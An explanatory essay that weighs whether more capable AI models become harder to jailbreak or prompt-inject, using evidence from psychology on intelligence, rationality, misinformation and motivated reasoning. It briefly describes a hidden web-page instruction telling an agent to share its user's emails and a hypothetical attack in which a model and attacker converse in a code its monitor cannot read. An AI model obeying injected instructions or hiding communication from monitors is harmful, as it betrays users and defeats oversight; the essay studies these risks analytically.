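# Does more capable AI become harder to exploit? What evidence about people implies

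## The question and the argument from human evidence

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers train them to follow users' instructions and to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. Carefully chosen input can make this training fail. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as dialogue for a novel. In a prompt injection, a model working for a user reads material that contains someone else's instructions and follows them against the user's wishes. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page containing commands, invisible to human visitors, for an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or sending email) to share its user's emails.

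AI models have become much better in recent years at mathematics, programming and most other things that researchers test. Researchers disagree about whether this improvement alone will make models harder to trick. Evidence about people can help answer the question, because psychologists have measured intelligence for over a century and have also studied who falls for deception and who holds on to false beliefs. If more intelligent people are not reliably harder to fool, that is some reason to doubt that more intelligent machines will be.

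### Two predictions

Optimists predict that a smarter system will see through tricks. Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, where his team has spent about two years looking for jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, he recalls a belief he encountered when he started, that once models got a bit smarter, they would understand the situation well enough that nobody could get harmful information out of them. Some people hold a similar belief about themselves. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an interview on the Complex Systems podcast, Goregaokar describes people who feel safe from the "Nigerian prince" email fraud because they consider themselves too smart for it. He expects that confidence to start failing, since language models make more sophisticated cons cheap to run.

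*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) cites Kokotajlo and colleagues as foreseeing AI that is impossible to jailbreak, a very strong form of the prediction, and objects that they offer no empirical evidence for it. The cited work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might build superhuman AI. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a model that the narrator calls "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists can get little use out of it while it runs on the company's own servers. In August, the company assures the President that the jailbreaks of earlier models "have been hammered out".

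This is weaker than the citation suggests. "Extremely robust" does not mean "impossible", and the August line is a company's assurance to a politician. In the same statement, OpenBrain calls its systems fully obedient, but the model it builds in September turns out not to be. Neither line attributes the improvement to capability, and "hammered out" sounds more like deliberate repair work. The scenario forecasts that developers will have jailbreaks largely under control by 2027, but it does not argue that intelligence gets rid of them.

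Experiments support a more limited version of the hopeful view. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, says that larger training runs alone had brought little if any robustness, but reports that models became significantly harder to attack when given more computation to reason before answering.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has raised the opposing worry for several years. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) wrote that people in AI safety had often assumed robustness would come naturally with capability, and they argued against counting on it. Their main example came from the board game Go, where programs ought to be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to withstand an opponent. Gleave and other researchers had trained an attacking program with less than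 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the attacker won 97% of its games against it.

They accept, however, that capability often improves robustness, and give the example of image classifiers, which resist attack better after pre-training (a first round of training on a large general dataset). They find it plausible that truly intelligent systems would lack many of today's weaknesses, though they are "deeply uncertain". They also suggest that people may have similar weaknesses, which are harder to find because human experiments are expensive and nobody can yet inspect a brain the way a programmer inspects a model. A year and a half later, Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, asked whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks, and called the answer "far from obvious".

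Few of these writers hold either prediction without qualification. The disagreement is about how much protection comes with capability, and whether anyone deploying a model can rely on it.

### What the terms mean

Capability means competence across many tasks. Intelligence tests measure it in people, and broad benchmarks measure it in models. Panfilov and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions from many subjects. AISI has used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which Davies himself calls a flawed measure. A model that answers more of these questions correctly counts as more capable, regardless of how it responds to attempts to trick it.

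Exploiting a person or a model means making them act against their own aims or instructions by choosing what they see. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who dresses as a bank manager and asks a fast-food worker for the night's cash. If the worker hands it over, the visitor has exploited the worker. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are ways to exploit a model.

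Robustness here means how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses the word more broadly, to include handling rare and extreme events that nobody planned, such as a market crash. A spam filter is a convenient example because its answer is plainly right or wrong. A spam email with a few odd characters added to the end is still spam, so a robust filter should still catch it. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) added a short string of text to the end of messages and measured robustness as the share of altered messages that the model still classified correctly.

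The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, on which an attack works. If a filter correctly sorts 100 emails and an attacker's additions make it misjudge 30 of them, the rate is 30%. Definitions differ considerably between studies. Panfilov and colleagues take the best result from up to 25 tries at each harmful request. If each try independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 25 works is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The same model could therefore have a rate of 5% in one study and 72% in another.

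Some testers measure effort instead of the percentage. Davies counts the hours his team needs to break a model. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

A targeted defence is training or a safeguard aimed specifically at manipulation, rather than a gain in general capability. For a person, it might be a bank's course on recognising telephone fraud. For a model, the standard example is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model, collect the inputs on which it fails, and train it on those inputs with the correct answers attached. They would train a spam filter, for instance, on the altered emails it had missed, labelled "spam". Another targeted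 defence is a separate program that monitors a chatbot's conversations and blocks harmful ones. This protects the chatbot without making it more capable.

### The argument

In these terms the argument from human evidence runs as follows.

1. In people, general capability does not bring reliable resistance to manipulation.
2. In people, capability can open new ways in. Some messages mislead only those who can understand them, and a good reasoner can build better justifications for a false belief.
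3. Language models resemble people in the respects that matter.
4. So, without targeted defences, more capable AI will not reliably become harder to exploit.

Premise 1 concerns differences between people, so it can be true even if people generally resist manipulation fairly well. Schneier on Security grants that people fall for tricks all the time, but holds that most of us recognise a scam most of the time, partly because an "interruption reflex" makes us stop and reconsider when something feels off. If that reflex is about as common among people who score low on intelligence tests as among those who score high, then general capability is not the reason people resist. A strong and steady link between ability and resistance would refute the premise if it held across many sorts of manipulation and against skilled manipulators. Goregaokar's fraud example shows why the manipulator's skill matters,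 since someone who has only ever met crude emails has learned little about how they would fare against a good con.

The conclusion already has support if models resemble people and ability does not reliably protect people, so premise 2 is not strictly needed. It adds a reason to expect that greater capability will sometimes make models easier to exploit. Premise 2 rests on two mechanisms, which need separate evidence. One is comprehension, since a trick that depends on understanding a subtle message cannot work on somebody who misses it. The other is rationalization, which means building a plausible justification for a conclusion one has already adopted.

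The argument depends mostly on the resemblance between people and models, which is also its vaguest part. People and models must be exploitable for similar reasons, and it isn't enough that both sometimes fall for lies. OpenAI made a general comparison of this sort in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, where it said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But the persistence of the problem does not imply that smarter models would be no better at resisting it.

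The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison because people can learn to spot social engineering, whereas prompt injection needs a technical fix from OpenAI. This is a fair point about who is responsible. It weakens the argument here less, because a course on scams is a targeted defence, and the conclusion is about what happens without one.

An argument by analogy can only make its conclusion more or less likely, and experiments on models are more direct evidence. But experiments can test only existing models, so evidence about people is still useful. Gleave and McLean leave open the possibility that systems with general, human-level ability are naturally robust, even though neither generality nor human-level skill is enough alone. People have both, and psychologists have studied them for a long time. If general intelligence made people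 hard to exploit, there should be signs of it in that research.

Because it specifies "without targeted defences", the argument also allows that capability may help indirectly. Gleave and McLean expect that advanced AI would bring far more money into robustness research and might do part of that research itself, although it would help attackers too. Howe and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from adversarial training than smaller ones. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still expect future AI to be very secure if somebody does the work of securing it.

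### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that more capable AI becomes harder to exploit may mean that capability does not guarantee robustness, that it does not improve robustness at all, or that it reduces it. These claims need very different evidence.

One capable system that an attacker can exploit is enough to show that capability does not guarantee security, and the Go result already provides one. Language models provide more examples. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Results were more mixed in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. All four were leading models at the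 time, so being near the frontier did not determine how secure a model was. FAR.AI credits the difference to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The conclusion of the human argument is similarly modest, though the word "reliably" makes it slightly stronger than a claim that a single counterexample could establish. It means that we cannot depend on more capable systems being harder to exploit, which is compatible with a weak trend in that direction.

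Showing that capability does not help is much harder. It requires models that differ in capability but share the same defences, and enough of them to rule out even a modest benefit. Commercial models do not meet that condition. AISI compared their GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, which is weak but not zero. Davies describes what appear to be the same data as a positive trend with undramatic effects. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which also reports on a large public competition, first notes a "non-negligible" tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, but then finds little or no consistent correlation when it looks at individual models.

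These figures do not isolate the effect of capability, because companies put very different amounts of work into their safeguards. If the makers of the most capable models also spend the most on defence, robustness could rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing. Uneven spending could also hide a real benefit from capability. Davies says that his team broke one model in about ten minutes but needed over seven hours for another released six months later, and he attributes improvements of that size to targeted investment. Howe and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They compared models of different sizes that had the same training and no special defences, and found that the larger models were not consistently more robust.

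To show that capability does harm, researchers would need to find either that robustness falls as capability rises while defences stay fixed, or that a particular attack works on a stronger model because that model can do something a weaker one cannot. AISI describes a possible example of such an attack, in which an attacker and a capable model converse in a language or code that a less capable monitoring program cannot read. Gleave guesses that jailbreaks resembling social engineering may become a worse problem as models improve, while enough adversarial training should stop cruder attacks, such as odd strings at the end of a message. If he is right, capability does harm for one sort of attack and may still do good overall. The overall effect would depend on which attacks people use, and determined attackers will use whichever one works.

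A negative correlation between capability and robustness would not settle the question either. Gleave and McLean describe a "robustness tax", a loss of ordinary performance that comes with making a system robust. Their example is DensePure, an image classifier with leading robustness in 2022. It got 84% of unaltered images right, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. If robustness lowers performance in this way, the best performers at any moment may well be systems whose developers did not make them robust. Those systems would be easier to exploit because of that omission, not because they were capable.

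## How far intelligence and good judgement come apart in people

The argument's first premise is that general capability does not make people reliably resistant to manipulation. Psychologists have seldom tested this directly. They have more often tested whether people with high intelligence scores avoid common reasoning errors, which is related because many manipulators work by provoking those errors. A car dealer who opens with an absurdly high price is using anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates. A butcher who calls meat 75% lean rather than 25% fat is using framing. If intelligent people made such errors much less often than everyone else, the premise would be doubtful.

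### Capacity and disposition

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued for decades that intelligence tests leave out much of what people mean by good thinking. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, call people rational when they act in ways that serve their goals and hold beliefs that fit the evidence. In one of their examples, a puzzle by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10p at once, but the bat would then cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5p. Almost any adult can do this sum, so people who answer 10p are usually able to find their mistake but don't. Frederick found many such people among students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard.

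Stanovich separates mental capacity, which intelligence tests measure, from thinking dispositions, the habits that decide whether people use it. These habits include checking a first answer and looking for evidence against one's own view. He coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. The "interruption reflex" that Schneier on Security credits with protecting people from scams would count as a disposition, and a very intelligent person might have a weak one.

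People also make errors because they lack relevant knowledge. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a test for it never misses a case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, their most common answer is 95%. The real figure is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test flags one who is ill and about 50 who are not. An intelligent and careful person who has never learned to count the false alarms can easily miss this. Learning to count them, like taking a course on telephone fraud, adds specific knowledge more than it raises intelligence.

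### When ability helps

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These biases include anchoring, framing, the conjunction effect, and the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to carry on with something because one has already paid for it. In the conjunction effect, people read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist activist, and tend to judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

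Studies of university students have found some biases to be unrelated to ability when each person sees only one version of a problem, which is called a between-subjects design. In one of these experiments, American students read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. One group read about a German car on sale in the United States, and 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. The other group read about the Ford Explorer on sale in Germany, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The stated danger was identical, so the gap reflects a preference for one's own side, which psychologists call myside bias. Students above the median in ability showed the same bias as students below it. None of the students were told to set their loyalties aside.

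Stanovich and West describe myside bias as virtually independent of intelligence. In one study, they asked a large group of students about matters on which people's own circumstances might colour their views. Smokers, for example, were less willing to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. They found this kind of bias on 15 questions, and it was not smaller among the students with higher ability on any of them.

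Other errors do become rarer as ability rises. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found this for four of them:

- Denominator neglect, for instance preferring a draw from a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a draw from one with 1 in 10, because eight sounds like more.
- Probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, many people guess red on about 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time. Always guessing red would make them right 70% of the time.
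- Belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; so cigarettes are good for the health" is valid logic, although its first premise is false.
- Matching bias, in a task where people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, many turn over the A and the 4, which match the rule. They should turn over the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would disprove it.

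Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps people override a first reaction only when something alerts them that they need to. The instructions for the cigarette problem include such an alert, because they tell people to ignore what they know about the world, but the car question has none.

Manipulators try not to give the warning. A fraudulent invoice, for example, looks like an ordinary one. If the explanation is right, intelligence should help least against tricks that resemble normal business, and more once something has made the target suspicious.

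Able people may also be slower to doubt their own judgement. Most of us think we are less biased than others, an error called the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) compared this blind spot with several signs of cognitive sophistication: self-reported scores on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), answers to puzzles like the bat and ball, and questionnaires about enjoying hard thought and being open-minded. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) recounts that people who scored higher on these measures had larger blind spots. Yet sophistication generally made no difference on tasks that measured actual biases, so the higher scorers had little reason to think themselves less biased. The people in Goregaokar's example who think they are too smart for email fraud may be making the same mistake.

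West and colleagues wrote that their finding about the blind spot ran against much of the literature, where most biases are either less common among more able people or unrelated to ability. They did not find that intelligent people are more biased in general.

### The case against a clean separation

Even Stanovich and West think that intelligence and rationality are related. They put the correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The true correlation is probably higher, because most tests of rationality are not very reliable.

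A reliable test ranks people in much the same order each time they take it. Luck and lapses of attention affect scores more when a test has only a few questions, and this noise weakens the correlation a researcher observes between that test and another. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If intelligence and some reasoning skill really correlate at 0.5, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the researcher will see a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26, which makes the relationship look about half as strong as it is.

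In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) removed most of the noise in individual tests by using latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The ability tests had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.91, while the rationality tests had reliabilities of only 0.44 to 0.69. After allowing for this unreliability, intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54.

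The correction noticeably changes the correlations for individual tests. In one of the rationality tests, people learned that a group contained, say, 996 women and 4 men, and then read a stereotypically male description of a randomly chosen member. The person was still much more likely to be a woman. Scores on this test correlated at only 0.33 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two tests (0.46 and 0.81) raises that to 0.54.

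A correlation of 0.54 is large by the standards of psychology, which is evidence against reading Stanovich's work as showing that intelligence has nothing to do with good judgement. But there are still many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, about a third of people with above-average intelligence will be below average in rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues also tested a model in which intelligence and rationality were the same thing, and it fitted their data significantly worse than one that treated them as separate.

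The figure also covers only part of what Stanovich means by rationality. It mostly reflects reasoning about probabilities, and Burgoyne and colleagues did not test myside bias. The card task contributed little, perhaps because it was so hard that the average participant solved fewer than one of its ten problems. The researchers left out their fourth test, on estimating probabilities from medical and similar evidence, because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. That result is evidence that rationality is not a single skill.

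Their results on the conjunction effect seem to contradict the 2008 studies. In Atlanta, people with higher scores on Raven's matrices avoided the error more often, with a correlation of 0.39. But these participants saw the two statements about the bank teller side by side and had to pick the more likely one. They did this for seven such problems, which gives an able person a good chance of spotting the trap. Both results fit the idea that ability helps mainly when people can see there is a problem to solve.

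Studying university students can also hide a link, because universities select for ability and their students therefore vary less in it. Toplak, West and Stanovich studied five reasoning tasks in young people at different stages of development. Performance on all five improved with cognitive ability, including resistance to framing and willingness to consider the other side of an argument, two areas where the student studies had found no connection. But Stanovich and West argue that even after correcting for unreliable tests and the narrow range of student ability, the correlations still allow large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality. Burgoyne's figure of 0.54, from a more varied sample, supports this.

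Correcting for unreliability scales up the observed correlation, so a correlation of zero stays at zero. Several of the correlations between intelligence and myside bias were at or very near zero. A noisy study could still miss a modest real effect, so these results are better evidence against a large protective effect of intelligence than against a small one.

### Telling true news from false

Spotting false news is closer to resisting manipulation than solving puzzles is, because false news is often written to deceive. In a typical experiment, people see a mix of true and false headlines and say which are accurate. Counting only the false headlines they catch can be misleading, because someone who calls every headline false will catch them all.

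Many researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates discrimination (how well someone tells true from false) from response bias (a lean towards answering "true" or "false" regardless of the headline). Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formula for discrimination:

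d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true headlines that a person accepts as true, and FA is the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose Anna accepts 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones. Her score is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Ben accepts 50% of the true headlines and 5% of the false ones, so his score is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. Ben accepts far fewer false headlines than Anna, but he is no better at telling them from true ones. He is more suspicious of all headlines, so he also rejects half of the true ones.

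*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Participants judged about 68% of headlines correctly. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions like the bat-and-ball problem, were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones. The estimated effect was 0.66 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81), the largest effect on discrimination in the main analysis. Higher scorers were also somewhat more inclined to call headlines false (−0.19), so part of their success with false headlines came from general suspicion.

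The estimated effect of education on discrimination was much smaller, at 0.07 (interval 0.00 to 0.13), and Sultan and colleagues do not count it as credible. More educated people also leaned slightly towards believing what they saw, whether or not it was true. Years of schooling are a crude measure of intelligence, but the two tend to go together, so this result is some evidence against the idea that intelligence protects people from false news.

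*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that gives a better sense of the size of the effect. In it, 760 Americans judged 32 headlines, half of them true, and about half of the participants had six seconds per headline. Among people without a time limit, cognitive reflection predicted discrimination with an estimate of 0.30 (interval 0.18 to 0.41). Cognitive reflection had no credible link to response bias, so the more reflective people were not noticeably more suspicious, unlike in the pooled data.

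The 0.30 is a difference in discrimination scores, not a correlation. It compares two people whose reflection scores are two standard deviations apart, roughly a high scorer and a low scorer. The average discrimination score was 1.44. If neither person leans towards calling headlines true or false, the high scorer would judge about 79% of headlines correctly and the low scorer about 74%. The advantage is real, but it amounts to only about one fewer mistake a day for someone who sees 20 headlines.

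The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, but it did not measurably reduce the advantage of reflective people. This is slightly surprising if they do better because they stop to check. The limit may have been too long to prevent checking, since people in a pilot study had typically taken about seven seconds without a limit.

Puebla and colleagues found a similar pattern when 634 people at five Chilean universities judged headlines about COVID-19. Cognitive reflection correlated at 0.18 with discrimination and at −0.02 with response bias. Discrimination was measured unreliably here too, as scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines correlated at only 0.40. Correcting for this would raise the 0.18 to about 0.24. The headlines were also fairly easy, and participants believed only 9% of the false ones, which left little room for reflective people to do better. Belief in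 pseudoscience correlated with discrimination at −0.37, about twice as strongly as reflection did. People's existing beliefs seem to have mattered more than their readiness to question a first answer.

The news studies are more encouraging for the optimists than the work on myside bias, but they measured cognitive reflection, not intelligence. A person can fail the bat-and-ball question by not stopping to check or by being poor with numbers, and Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the test measures. Their 2022 experiment used a version with less arithmetic. One question asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place, and the answer is second. If the habit of checking accounts for most of the effect, the results are compatible with the premise, because a highly capable person can lack the habit. If capacity accounts for most of it, the premise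 depends on the benefit being modest.

### Tests without an opponent

Almost none of these tasks include an adversary who adapts. The bat-and-ball question sets the same trap for everyone, and nobody tries a different trap on the participants who avoid it. A direct test of the premise would let a deceiver choose each message based on the person's earlier responses, and would measure whether more intelligent people resisted better.

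Participants in the news experiments also know to look for falsehoods, because the researchers ask them whether each headline is accurate. In the 2022 experiment, they earned five pence for every correct answer. If ability helps most when people have been warned, these experiments may exaggerate how much it helps someone scrolling through a feed while distracted.

Researchers may even discard the material that would interest a manipulator most. When Sultan and colleagues chose headlines for their 2022 experiment, they removed those that a large majority of people in earlier tests had judged correctly and those that a large majority had judged incorrectly. This is sensible if the aim is to compare people, since a headline that fools nearly everyone reveals little about who is more gullible, but a propagandist would want to reuse such a headline.

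Manipulators can also tamper with the cues people use to decide what to believe. In the pooled data, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they saw the source (an effect of 0.44), but a fraudster can copy a newspaper's name and logo. People were also much more likely to call a headline true if it felt familiar, whether or not it was true (an effect of 1.03). That estimate comes from only six studies, but it agrees with many experiments in which repeating a statement makes people more inclined to believe it. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that repetition has this effect on people at different levels of cognitive ability, and even on people who already know the right answer.

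## Whether skilled reasoners are better at defending false beliefs

The argument's second premise rests partly on the idea that skilled reasoners are better at rationalizing. A person who reasons well may find a flaw in almost any evidence they dislike, and so keep a false belief that a less able person would have given up. Psychologists call reasoning "motivated" when people steer it towards a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Motivated reasoners work like lawyers, who start with a client to defend and then look for arguments, and a more skilled lawyer can defend a weaker case.

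The best-known evidence that skilled reasoners are better at defending false beliefs comes from an experiment by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and three other researchers. They circulated a draft in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. Other teams have since repeated or adapted the experiment many times, and most did not find the result that made it famous.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

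In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked them what the results meant. For some participants, the study was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. A table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse among those who had used the cream for two weeks and those who had not.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
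|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better than patients who didn't. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), which later reused the table, reports that 223 of 298 patients (74.8%) got better with the cream and 107 of 128 (83.6%) got better without it. The raw counts make the cream look effective, because only 75 of its users got worse and twice as many patients got better with it as without it. These counts are misleading because more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't.

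Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. The shortcuts misled most participants. Across the whole experiment, 59% answered incorrectly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the data showed the cream was effective. The rest saw the numbers presented as a study of American cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. They had to say whether crime was more likely to rise or fall in cities with a ban. This study also had two versions, one in which the ban reduced crime and one in which it increased it. Liberals in the United States tend to support such bans and conservatives tend to oppose them, so most people would have preferred one answer to the other.

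Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including proportions and probabilities. On the skin-cream problem, people with higher scores did better, and politics made no real difference. The problem was hard. Fewer than half of the people who scored in the top half on numeracy solved it, though about 75% of those in the top tenth did.

On the gun problem, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly, and people did much better when the right answer suited their politics. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that people who got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if it contradicted their side. For people who got seven right, the difference was 45 points.

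People interpret data more accurately when the correct interpretation is politically welcome. A separate finding, amplification, is that this partisan gap is larger among more numerate people. The second premise needs amplification or something like it, because a gap of the same size at every level of skill would not make skilled people any easier to mislead than less skilled people.

Kahan and colleagues attribute both findings to what they call identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but a person who disagrees with their social circle can lose friends, trust and even work. People therefore have a practical reason to read the evidence in their group's favour, and numerate people are better equipped to do so. They accept the answer a shortcut gives if they like it, and look harder and work out the proportions if they don't. Less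 numerate people often cannot work out the proportions.

This would apply to few questions. Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and Kahan's team expects good reasoners to use their skill well on such topics. But they note that a factual question can become a sign of group loyalty through "strategic calculation" as well as by accident, so a manipulator might try to make that happen.

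### Where the larger gap came from

Numeracy widened the partisan gap because it helped participants more when the right answer was welcome, not because it led them to get more answers wrong. When the right answer was welcome, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, the estimated benefit of numeracy was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

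Even at face value, the experiment supports the argument's first premise better than its second. It suggests that skill gives little protection when the truth is unwelcome. To show that skill does harm, the researchers would have needed to find that numerate people did worse than others on unwelcome data.

They were also unlikely to catch anyone reasoning their way into a falsehood, because a careful reading of their tables always corrected the error that a quick reading produced. A better test of rationalization would use data whose obvious reading was correct but unwelcome, and would let a clever person try to explain it away. For example, they might divide the cities by size and region until one small group seemed to support their side, then argue that this group was the one that mattered.

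The estimate of amplification is also imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 36. Even if it were 20, a repeat of the experiment with the same precision would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in ten, so one failed replication would be weak evidence against amplification.

### Repeating the experiment

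The partisan gap has appeared in several countries and on several topics. In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,015 Swedish adults similar tables about refugees and crime. People answered correctly 69.3% of the time when the result fitted their outlook and 50.5% when it did not. Connor and colleagues found a gap, though with fairly weak statistical evidence, among 746 mostly British participants who read about the effect of a stricter immigration policy on radicalization.

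Amplification has a much worse replication record. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts ten independent attempts to reproduce it. One succeeded, in an Australian study of climate change. Six failed, and three had mixed results. Four of the ten studies, including Lind's, share two authors from Linköping University in Sweden, so the ten represent fewer than ten separate research groups.

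Connor's team is one of the six. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford fewer than half that number, which made amplification harder to detect. Their numeracy test was also fairly easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it may not have identified the very numerate people among whom Kahan found the largest effect. Still, their estimate of amplification was close to zero and far from statistically significant.

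Connor and his co-authors' list of earlier work looks more favourable to Kahan than Stagnaro's does. It includes four successful replications, one of them by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 participants. But Connor's team uses "motivated numeracy" for both the partisan gap and amplification, and says it reproduced motivated numeracy even though it found no amplification. A study can therefore count as a success on their list without having found that numerate people were more biased.

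In 2017, Kahan and Peters responded to the failed replications with a paper whose title called rumours of nonreplication "greatly exaggerated". They argued that a test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that many of the failed replications used small groups of people who were easy to recruit. This complaint is reasonable for some of the studies. One, by Ballarini and Sloman, had only 55 participants, and a guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether it counted as a convincing replication.

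Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed their experiment to meet the objection. They used a probability sample, drawing participants at random from a list covering the population instead of relying on volunteers, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the sample would be representative enough. All 2,355 participants saw a political table with Kahan's numbers, whereas only about half of Kahan's 1,111 participants did. Each person was assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

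People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also answered correctly more often, by almost the same amount whether the right answer suited their politics (an estimate of 0.111) or went against them (0.110).

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern seemed to reverse. The partisan gap was about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and about 2 points among those above it. This reversal was not statistically significant and, with fewer than 500 people per topic, could easily be chance. Taxation was the only topic that leaned in Kahan's direction, and that result was not significant either. The combined result for all five topics is much stronger evidence because it uses the whole sample. It makes a large, general amplification effect unlikely, but a particular topic could still show one.

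### When results depend on the topic

Two Swedish studies are more compatible with amplification. Persson and co-authors recorded their methods and predictions before collecting data for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro's team describes the results of that study as mixed, while Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), describe it as a failure to replicate Kahan's finding about numeracy.

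Strömbäck's own experiment had about 1,200 participants and covered two political topics. In one table, companies with gender quotas had performed worse than others. People who cared more about equality in the labour market than about companies' freedom to choose whom to hire were 13 percentage points less likely to interpret it correctly. In another, crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. People who saw themselves more as Swedes than as citizens of the world were 14 points less likely to interpret that one correctly.

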